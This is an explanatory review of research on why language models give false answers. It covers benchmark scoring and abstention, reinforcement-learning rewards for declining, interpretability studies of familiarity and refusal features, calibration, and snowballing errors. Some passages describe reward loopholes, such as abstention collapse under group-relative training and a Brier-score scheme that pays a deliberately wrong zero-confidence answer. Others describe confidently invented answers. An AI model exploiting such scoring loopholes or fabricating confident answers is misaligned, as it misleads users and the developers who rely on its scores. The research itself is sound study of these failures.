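When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, so it scored lower in the ordinary test because it guessed less often, not because it had less knowledge. Even so, fewer than half of the answers it gave in the rerun were right.

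### Do benchmarks really drive training?

The argument about grading depends on how developers respond to scores. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but claims that developers use scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so whatever raises accuracy tends to be kept. This is a reasonable account of how a competitive industry behaves, but neither version of the paper tests it. A direct test would check whether developers trained or selected models differently after a leaderboard's scoring changed.

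The influence is more direct when a benchmark is also training material. In *reinforcement learning*, a common form of post-training, a program scores the model's replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) discusses GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that some developers use for this. A reply is rewarded only if it contains the right number, so declining to answer is never rewarded. The paper argues that changing how benchmarks are scored would affect training only where the benchmark is also used as training data.

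Accuracy scores give developers an incentive to build models that guess, but they don't force developers to do so. OpenAI released one of the models in its own comparison even though it abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions, which lowered its accuracy. The *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, has also become widely used since then.

### What abstention costs

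*KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to describe people, places and things, shows both the benefit and the drawback of abstaining. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave correct descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated about 30.0% of the time and Gemma about 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. Other models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined around half of the questions. The paper suggests that when a model declines, it should at least tell users where to find reliable information.

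The loss from abstaining depends on how many of the skipped questions the model would have guessed right. In the rerun of SimpleQA, telling GPT-5-mini to guess produced about six more right answers for every 100 questions and about 56 more wrong ones. Most users would be better off without those guesses, though the harm from a wrong one varies. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit.

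### Telling a model what an error costs

Since no single penalty suits every use, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an *open rubric*. A good model would then guess freely when errors aren't penalized and abstain more as the penalty rises.

Researchers tested a simple safeguard on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the question did not mention scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its score with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

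With the rule stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. But at zero penalty, the researchers changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

The models generally declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but they still answered far too often. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

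Dongsun Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found a weaker response in smaller models. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. An instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

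The models evidently responded to the option to abstain and ignored the penalty for errors. Without the added line, they also made inconsistent decisions on as many as 40% of one version's questions. For example, they declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which no model following the rule with fixed beliefs could do.

The models' poor estimates of their own accuracy were only part of the problem. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right, and on average their decisions to answer or abstain still barely depended on the threshold. A model given a probability of 80% should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.037.

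Moon also used a separate program to decide when to abstain. It compared the model's estimated chance of being right with the threshold, so abstentions could never fall as the threshold rose. But correcting the model's estimates required questions with known answers. When Moon corrected the estimates using one set of questions and tested the program on another, it did worse at the 75% threshold than the simple "I abstain" line.

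These results may not apply to the largest models, which did respond to the stated penalties in Kalai and colleagues' test. But they show that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is taking into account how likely it is to be right.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead hides its scoring rule from the products it tests, which answer from retrieved documents. It deducts 4 points for each error, which suits a confidence threshold of 80%. Hiding the rule lets the test measure how often the products abstain in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues accept that hidden rules have this advantage, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

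### Rewarding abstention during training

Developers can also penalize errors during reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" and found that the size of the reward controlled the balance between accuracy and false answers. Moderate rewards cut false answers considerably without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

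*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) went further and gave an expression of uncertainty the same reward as a right answer. A model could earn the full reward by expressing uncertainty on every question, but the trained version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did not. It abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which covers well-known and obscure subjects, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, which has difficult science questions. The paper's explanation is that keeping the right answers and replacing only the doubtful ones earns the reward with the least change to the model.

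Training does not always stop at such a balance. *KARL* (2026) examined a scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Models trained this way abstained too much early on and then got stuck.

Training of this kind often samples several replies to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives six wrong answers, scored −1 each, and two abstentions, scored 0. The average is −0.75, so the abstentions score above it and become more likely. *KARL* found that groups containing only errors and abstentions dominated what the models learned about abstaining. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it gets wrong, and the habit can spread to questions it could have answered. If all eight replies become abstentions, they score the same, and training no longer favours any reply over another.

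*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) explains this collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' programme. Even when a scoring rule gives the ideal behaviour the highest score, training may be unable to reach it.

One remedy is to vary the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for models that search the web. Before training, the researchers estimate the model's chance of answering each question correctly, and the basic reward for abstaining is 1 minus that chance. If the chance is 60%, abstaining earns 0.4 and answering earns 0.6 on average, so the model should answer. If the chance is 30%, abstaining earns 0.7 and answering earns 0.3 on average, so it should abstain. The reward is adjusted further during training if the model abstains too often or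 too rarely.

Another remedy is to have the model always answer and state its confidence, instead of abstaining. Training then rewards it for being right and for stating its confidence accurately. A common measure of that accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore gets a penalty of 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.09 at 30%. A separate program can then withhold the answers with low confidence.

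The reward for being right has to outweigh the penalty for inaccurate confidence. Suppose a right answer earned only 0.5 points and the Brier score were subtracted in full. A model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.06 points on average by giving its best answer, even if it correctly stated its confidence as 30%. It could avoid that loss by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

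## What happens inside a model that answers when it should decline?

In some models, recognising a name can switch off the tendency to decline, even when the model lacks the fact the user wants. Researchers have found internal signals for familiar and unfamiliar names. By changing those signals, they have made models refuse questions about famous people and invent details about people who don't exist.

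These experiments are the most direct evidence that familiarity can cause false answers. However, most used small models, and the names were of people, films, songs and cities, not everyday things such as feet. Work from 2026 suggests that the kind of fact also matters, and that some models contain a signal for unfamiliar names but never decline.

### How researchers find and steer features

A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to one concept. Researchers therefore train a second program, often a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild each list by adding together a few patterns from a large collection. They read the passages in which a pattern is most active and give it a label, such as "unfamiliar name". A labelled pattern is called a *feature*. In *steering*, researchers raise or lower a feature to see how the output changes. The simplest method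 replaces the list x with x + αd, where d is the feature's pattern and α is the strength, which can be negative. If raising the "unfamiliar name" feature makes the model decline, the feature can influence that decision rather than merely accompany it.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They took nearly 35,000 names of basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata and asked the model for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

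They then scored each feature by the difference between how often it was active on known names and on unknown ones. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 85 points. The researchers kept the features that separated the two groups best across all four types of name. One of these was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan", to a film called "20 Angry Men" and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", so a small change to a famous name could activate it.

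Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features were tracking something simpler, such as how predictable the words of a name are, and found almost no correlation in ordinary text. They also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature was active on only 6% of the titles, but the unknown-name feature was active on only 53%.

To test cause and effect, the researchers put 100 questions about unknown names to the version of Gemma that Google had trained as an assistant. It declined some of them without steering, and almost all of them when the researchers raised the unknown-name feature. Raising the feature also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

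Steering in the other direction, by raising the known-name feature, reduced refusals only slightly, but it did lead the model to invent answers. Gemma normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but made up an answer with the feature raised. Refusals fell much more when the researchers altered the model so that it could no longer produce the unknown-name pattern.

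The researchers first found both features in the pretrained model, which Google had not yet trained to decline anything. Post-training therefore probably connected an existing recognition signal to refusal instead of creating a new one.

The features also seem to affect whether the model can retrieve a fact. Components called *attention heads* carry information from one part of the text to another, and some carry facts about a name to the place where the answer begins. Raising the known-name feature increased the weight these heads gave to the name, while raising the unknown-name feature reduced it, even when the name was famous.

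Steering at this strength is crude. In the main test, the researchers used a strength (α) between 400 and 550, which added a pattern about twice as large as the model's own activity. They also asked Gemma where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, was born, and published its replies at a range of strengths. Without steering, Gemma answered Berlin. At a strength of 200 it declined to answer, at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 its reply began with a fragment of a word.

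The results were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, raising the known-name feature did not reduce refusals. The study is therefore strong evidence that a signal of unfamiliarity can make a model refuse, but weaker evidence that a signal of familiarity can make it invent facts.

### Claude declines by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a more complete mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features and used it to map which features raised or lowered others for a particular question. They then steered the real model to check the map.

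The researchers' main example is a question about Michael Batkin, an unknown person. When they gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a user's question, Claude apologised and replied that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

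When Claude replied to the question, features related to sport pushed it towards naming a sport, but a stronger group of features, which the researchers labelled "can't answer", pushed it towards an apology.

Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant boosted the "can't answer" features, so Claude's default is to decline. Features for unfamiliar names also boosted them. The unfamiliar-name features appeared to be active by default too, because any first name helped to activate them.

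When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated groups of "known answer" and "known entity" features. Those groups suppressed the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and Claude answered "Basketball". In this account, Claude declines by default and answers when recognition suppresses that default.

The researchers tested this explanation by raising the activity of the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. Both their paper and Anthropic's plain-language summary report that Claude then made up an answer instead of apologising, but they differ on how consistent the answer was. Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude's choice of sport as seemingly random and mention chess as one of the results, while the summary says Claude answered "quite consistently" that Batkin plays chess. The paper is the better guide because it describes the experiment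 in more detail.

Lowering the "known answer" features during the question about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But raising the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline that question, although a similar change had worked in Gemma. The steering also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

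### A recognised name and a missing fact

The same mechanism can go wrong without any steering. When the researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Claude declined when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team.

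Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, although more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. None of the "known answer" features was active for Batson. When the researchers lowered these features enough during the Karpathy question, Claude declined to answer it too.

The Karpathy example is less extreme than the errors in Anthropic's summary, where Claude knows only the name. Claude had learned that Karpathy works on deep learning, which is why its wrong answer was a deep-learning paper, but it lacked the particular fact in the question or could not retrieve it. Once it no longer refused, it gave a well-known answer from the right field, much as ChatGPT gave popular but wrong birthplaces for basketball players.

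This mechanism should produce errors around recognised names because the signal depends largely on the name, which may have appeared thousands of times in the training data without the fact the user wants. The risk of a false answer should be greatest when the name is common enough for the model to recognise but the fact is too rare for it to have learned. That risk does not necessarily rise steadily with fame, because a model has usually learned more about a celebrity than about a minor public figure.

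The following table gives a made-up example in which a model receives 100 questions about each of three groups of people.

| Group | Declined | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Recognised people with few learned facts | 10 | 30 | 60 | 67% |
| Celebrities | 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |

The model's answers become more accurate as fame increases, in line with the research on rare facts. But most of its false answers are about the middle group, because it declines nearly all the questions about strangers. Errors would therefore fall with fame in a study that left out refusals, but peak in the middle group in a study that counted false answers per question.

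Tests of what models write about people of varying fame support part of this prediction. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measured how many models in a panel recognised various groups of names. Models often replied "unknown" about groups that few of them recognised and almost never about groups that all of them recognised. But some models produced a confident biography for every name. Recognition cannot explain why those models answer, because they have no refusal that recognition could switch off.

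### From people's names to feet

Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal mechanism in one small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a handful of questions. They report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Anthropic says that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needs a few hours to understand each result. The study shows that the mechanism exists in this model, but not how many of the model's false answers it causes.

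The examples are also all names of people. Nobody appears to have traced what happens when a user asks about an ordinary noun such as "foot". The mechanism might matter there because the "can't answer" features are active both when Claude lacks information and when it corrects or questions the premise of a user's question. If a very familiar word suppressed them, Claude might become less likely to object to a question that assumes a foot has eyes. This is a guess, and researchers could test it by tracing the same nonsense question with familiar and unfamiliar nouns.

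The mechanism cannot explain the original answer about the foot. GPT-3 had no post-training when Kevin Lacker questioned it, so it probably had no default refusal that the word "foot" could suppress. It behaved like Claude completing the unfinished sentence about Batkin.

The "basilar ganglia" error does not fit well either. The features in Claude and Gemma responded to a name in the user's question, but Med-Gemini introduced the nonexistent name itself while describing a scan. In a different test, where a user asked about the name, a feature that can detect the extra letter in "Michael Joordan" might also detect "basilar ganglia".

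### Some kinds of fact are easier to invent

Recognizing a name cannot be the only influence on whether a model answers, because models also invent answers about names they have never encountered. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that these inventions depend on the kind of fact the user asks for.

They call a kind of fact a *relation*. For example, one relation connects a landmark to its country and another connects a company to its chief executive. A relation is *linear* if a single rule of multiplication and addition can turn the model's numbers for any subject into roughly its numbers for the right answer:

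ô = W s + b

Here s is the list of numbers for the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and ô is the predicted list for the answer, which should resemble the list for France. W, a table of multipliers, and b, a list that is added, are the same for every landmark.

The researchers worked out W and b from three-quarters of the real examples they had for each relation and tested the rule on the rest. They scored it by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

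Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

In this formula, o is the model's actual list for the right answer. If the subject's list has a similarity of 0.05 to the answer's list, and applying the rule raises this to 0.97, the score is the difference, 0.92. In the published examples, the score is 0.94 for a landmark's country, 0.92 for a star's constellation and only 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

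Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation gives a model an easy way to produce an answer even when it has never encountered the subject. For example, the rule linking landmarks to countries leads towards the region of the model's number space that contains countries, so applying it to a landmark that does not exist may still give a result close to a real country.

To test this, they invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about them. Any specific answer counted as a hallucination. One model placed the nonexistent Tedoso Hall in the United States, and another reply put the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius. The more linear a relation was, the more often the models answered instead of declining. The correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models, so linearity accounted for about a third to 70% of the variation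 between relations in how often the models answered.

The result also held in two larger Mistral models, with a correlation of 0.897 in the one with 24 billion parameters and 0.584 in the one with 123 billion. The weaker correlation in the largest model could be due to chance, since each correlation was calculated from only 15 relations.

Models also invented answers for less linear relations, but of a different sort. When asked for the head of the nonexistent company Dalete Systems, a model replied "Golan Vekstein", a name it seems to have made up. In a test with real subjects, the models' wrong answers were more often real things of the right type when the relation was more linear, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. A wrong answer about a linear relation may therefore be harder to spot, because a reader who looks it up will find a real country or constellation.

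When the models answered questions about real subjects, they were right more often about the more linear relations. Linear structure may help a model learn facts as well as invent them.

The researchers acknowledge that the study is correlational. They did not steer the models to make a relation more or less linear. Relations also differ in ways other than linearity. There are only about 200 countries, and a few of them are the answer for a large share of landmarks, so "United States" is an easy guess with or without a linear rule. The researchers' checks suggest that linearity adds something beyond easy guessing, but they could not fully separate the two. They also told the models to answer with a single short phrase, and changing that instruction altered how often the models declined.

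If the explanation is right, it complements the mechanism in Claude, where features that pushed it towards naming a sport competed with features that pushed it to apologise. Recognition weakens the push to apologise, and an easily produced answer could strengthen the push to answer. On this account, asking which nerve supplies a muscle may be more likely to prompt a fabricated answer than asking who first described the muscle, because there are so few likely nerves. Lu and colleagues don't include either relation among their examples.

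### Familiarity is not knowledge

Several studies from 2026 distinguish a model's familiarity with a name from the reliability of its answers. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested 12 models on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. The real names ranged from obscure to famous, as measured by page views on Polish Wikipedia.

For each model, Brzezinka trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates whether the name in a question is real. It uses the model's internal numbers at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. Given one real and one invented name, the probes for the largest model in each of four families picked the real one 86% to 93% of the time. A classifier that used only the names' spelling did so 79% of the time, so spelling explains only part of the result.

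In the Polish models Bielik and PLLuM, the probe's estimate also rose with a name's popularity. The correlations averaged between 0.28 and 0.57, compared with at most 0.11 for Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Model size does not explain the difference, since Qwen3 hardly improved between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Two PLLuM models, which their developers made by training general models further on Polish text, scored well above those general models. The signal therefore seems to reflect how much text about a name the model was trained on.

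Accuracy rose with popularity too. The largest Bielik model was right 6% of the time about the least popular tenth of the names and 68% of the time about the most popular tenth. Nearly a third of its answers were wrong even about the names it had presumably encountered most often.

An earlier paper by the same author, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), found that the ability to recognize names and the ability to describe them accurately develop at different rates. A Bielik model with 1.5 billion parameters already had an internal signal that almost perfectly separated famous names from invented ones. But it often made up details about the famous names, a problem that decreased steeply as model size increased to 11 billion parameters. Famous and invented names are easy to tell apart, so the near-perfect result is little evidence of how well the signal works on names in between.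 The signal also scored invented names and real but obscure ones similarly, so it can't show whether something exists.

Ferrando and colleagues had already found a hint of this separation. Among questions that a related Gemma model answered, a different feature was associated with wrong answers. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the feature was more active for the wrong one about 73% of the time. It also responded to text about undisclosed or undecided matters, such as a fire whose cause was under investigation.

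### A signal that three of four models ignored

The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models each gave 1,600 answers, 400 of them about invented names. They never declined, even though their internal numbers contained a usable sign that the invented names were unfamiliar. Brzezinka does not establish why some models use this sign to decline and others do not.

Gemma 4 did decline, so Brzezinka used its 12-billion-parameter version for a steering experiment. The questions were in Polish and concerned 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The table shows the share of questions the model declined.

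| Athletes | No steering | Steered towards "familiar" | Steered towards "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Real but obscure | 81% | 0% | Not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | Not reported |

When steered towards "familiar", the model wrote fluent biographies of athletes who did not exist. This effect was much larger than the one Ferrando and colleagues found when they steered the smaller Gemma 2 the same way, and it greatly strengthens the case that a familiarity signal can cause invention. Adding random patterns of the same size never caused a refusal and usually produced garbled text, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model.

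Brzezinka changed the model's numbers at every word, not just at the end of the question, where the probe had measured familiarity. As with other strong steering experiments, the result shows that the pattern can control refusal, but not that it normally does. Brzezinka acknowledges this and notes that the pattern came from the same athletes used in the test, which may have exaggerated the effect.

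Without steering, Gemma 4's refusals also depended on the type of subject. It declined 52% to 64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians but only 3% of those about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to caution about biographies rather than a difference in knowledge. If other models have learned similar caution, results for people's names may overstate how often they decline questions about cities, muscles or bones. No one seems to have made this comparison for anatomy.

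### Models that answer by default

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found the reverse of Claude's default in a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei asked it 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in its training text, and events after that text ended.

Qwen declined 147 questions, all about the later events. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong Best Actor winner at the 1968 Oscars. Nearly every question about later events mentioned a year, so Qwen probably declined because of the recent dates, not just because it didn't know the answers.

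Kazei searched for a feature that marked an answer as invented and found none. When Qwen lacked a fact, it seemed to answer the same way it ordinarily does. Claude refuses by default, and recognition has to suppress that refusal before it answers, whereas Qwen seems to answer unless something prompts a refusal. Refusing by default is therefore not a general property of language models.

Before Qwen wrote a word, its internal numbers helped to predict whether it would decline or give a wrong answer. A probe trained on those numbers was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best prediction from the question alone. The gain was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and too small to be reliable for Llama 3.2 3B.

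Steering could make Qwen begin every reply like a refusal, but only about a third of those replies were refusals, and in the rest it went on to answer the question. Kazei got the same proportion by forcing the model to start with the words of a refusal, without changing its internal numbers. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers unchanged. The pattern therefore seems to control how a reply begins rather than what the model has learned.

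This matters for the earlier experiments because Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, such as statements about lacking access to real-time information. A reply could contain such a phrase and still invent an answer. Their result of almost 100% is probably close to correct, though. Kazei also steered Gemma 2 2B, the model they had used, and 87% of its replies were complete refusals when the steering was strong, compared with only 30% to 40% when it was weaker.

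## Why do false answers sound certain, and do readers notice?

False answers often sound certain because a chatbot's wording gives little sign of the probability the model assigned to its answer. The model also assigns a high probability to some false answers, so those would sound certain even if the wording matched the probability. Readers who don't know the right answer are only slightly better than chance at telling which answers are false.

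### How post-training affects calibration

Post-training tends to make models more accurate but less well calibrated. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They treated the probability a model gave each option as its confidence in that option. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in a chatbot's usual conversation format raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and calibration error by another 2.7 points.

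The size of the effect varied between models. In the conversation format, Llama 3.1 70B had a calibration error of 11%, compared with 6% for its pretrained version. For the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, the error rose from 6% to 42%.

Post-training can therefore inflate the answer probability. A guess that had a probability of 0.4 in the pretrained model might have 0.8 afterwards, and a confident sentence would then match the model's probability but not its accuracy. One cause may be the programs that score replies during post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding by Leng and others that these programs often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct.

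Models are also more confident in an answer that appears to be their own. The researchers showed each model a question and a proposed answer, placed either in the model's reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Models rated the same answer higher when it was in their own reply, by an average of 18 points when they gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

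This is surprising because post-training can also teach models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. That would have raised the ratings of the user's answers instead.

Moving the answer to the user's message before asking for a rating improved calibration without any retraining. The test was somewhat biased towards this remedy because the models rated all four options for each question and three were wrong, so almost any general drop in confidence would have helped.

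Information about uncertainty seems to survive post-training. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used patterns linked to confidence in pretrained models to steer how much confidence their post-trained versions stated. This worked in all three model families. The paper suggests that post-trained models may still contain the signal but not express it in their answers.

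### Do models hedge when they are wrong?

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hedges such as "probably" or "my best guess is" distinguish wrong answers from right ones. People rated how confident various sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. The researchers trained a small program to imitate those ratings, then used it to score how confident models' answers to the short factual questions in SimpleQA sounded, counting an abstention as zero.

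The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer sounded more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% means the wording did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Plain question | Told to hedge when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 55% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 70% |
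| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 57% |

Without special instructions, the wording of most of these models was nearly useless as a guide. GPT-5-mini did better, probably because it declines to answer so many SimpleQA questions, but it scored only 54% on an easier set.

Telling the models to hedge improved most of their scores a good deal but hardly changed GPT-5's. When the researchers instead asked GPT-5 to state its confidence as a number, its score was 72%, so it could produce a useful estimate that its ordinary wording left out.

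Models can be trained to hedge without being told to. Tao and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on sentences whose hedges matched how much its repeated answers varied. Without instructions to hedge, its score rose from 50% to 73% on the easier questions but reached only 58% on SimpleQA. Hedges are also imprecise. The researchers acknowledge that one reader might take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence and another 70%. All the models discussed here date from 2025 or earlier.

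In the same study, GPT-5's hedges were more accurate when it reasoned in writing before answering. But in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), pretrained models that were well calibrated on mathematics questions when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first.

Medical answers often include a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor. The disclaimer doesn't indicate which statement might be wrong, even though it can look like hedging. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten imaginary eye emergencies and found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1's answers carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

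Disclaimers can also disappear where a mistake is hard to spot. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a test on low back pain, 82.8% of answers to written questions had a disclaimer, compared with 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 gave none with images. Older models included them more often with images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 60% to 97% of answers about hip X-rays from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude.

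### Certain and wrong about a fact the model has learned

Better hedging cannot expose a false answer when the model gives that answer a high probability. A model sometimes gives such an answer to a question that it gets right in another context. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for these errors in seven open models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

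Researchers first established which answers each model had learned. Each model answered each general-knowledge question six times, once using its most likely tokens and five times with some randomness. A question counted as known only if the model consistently gave exactly the reference answer.

The researchers then asked the known questions again after a short introduction, in which either a child asks for help with a school project or two students called Alice and Bob prepare for a test. The models got some of these questions wrong, even though they were again choosing their most likely tokens. The researchers discarded between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors to avoid counting synonyms and similar variations.

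They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by *semantic entropy*, which groups repeated answers to a question by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. For each measure they chose the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the certain side of the cutoff. Post-training made this worse. About a fifth of the pretrained Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. After post-training, about a fifth of its errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

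These percentages cover only errors on known questions after the two introductions, so they do not show how often an ordinary user would see one. The Alice and Bob introduction is also a doubtful test. It describes Alice as the smarter student, mentions that Bob only needs to pass, recommends guessing over leaving a blank, and has Bob answer the questions. A model could write a wrong answer because Bob would be likely to give one. The child's introduction has no such character, but the models made high-certainty errors after it too.

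The high-certainty errors recurred across the two introductions more often than chance would predict. For the post-trained Mistral model on one set of questions, 36% of the high-certainty errors that occurred after either introduction occurred after both, compared with 8% for randomly chosen groups of errors of the same size.

*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), tested the division into known and unknown questions by steering the models towards correct answers. Steering cannot supply a fact that a model never learned, so it should help mainly with known questions. It reduced errors by up to 22% on known questions and by less than 8% on unknown ones. This supports the division, although most errors on known questions remained. High-certainty errors made up 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions, much as before.

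Many hallucination detectors rely on uncertainty, so they miss false answers that a model gives with high certainty. Suppose a model answers "the median nerve" nine times out of ten when the right answer is the ulnar nerve. Because the answers mostly agree, the semantic entropy is low and the detector accepts the false answer. A stricter cutoff would catch more false answers but also reject many right ones, because models often give correct answers with low certainty. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the detection method that measured how much repeated answers differed missed the most high-certainty errors. In the follow-up, a classifier trained on the model's internal numbers beat existing methods by only 1% to 5%.

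Kim and colleagues would call these errors semantic illusions, because a different wording produces the right answer. Familiarity may explain some of them, since models tend to be more confident when the director or singer they wrongly name often appears alongside the subject.

### How one false statement leads to another

A chatbot usually follows its answer with an explanation, and if the answer is false, the explanation is likely to contain more false statements. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT on 1,500 yes-or-no questions. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities.

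Both models began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before working out the problem. That word then stayed in the text, and the most likely continuation was an argument supporting it. For example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9685.

In a new conversation, the researchers then asked each model about its own supporting claim, such as whether 9677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models therefore had the information to reject most of these claims, but had made them to fit the first word of the reply.

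The questions about primes are the weakest evidence for this. A model that answered "no" to everything would deny that 9677 is prime and then correctly deny that 13 divides it, without any snowballing. The questions about senators and flights are more convincing, because the model had to switch from a false "yes" to a correct "no".

Telling the models to think step by step removed the errors about senators and reduced the others to at most 30% of answers. Today's reasoning models work this way by default, so they are less likely to commit to an answer in the first word. But a false statement can still appear early in the reasoning.

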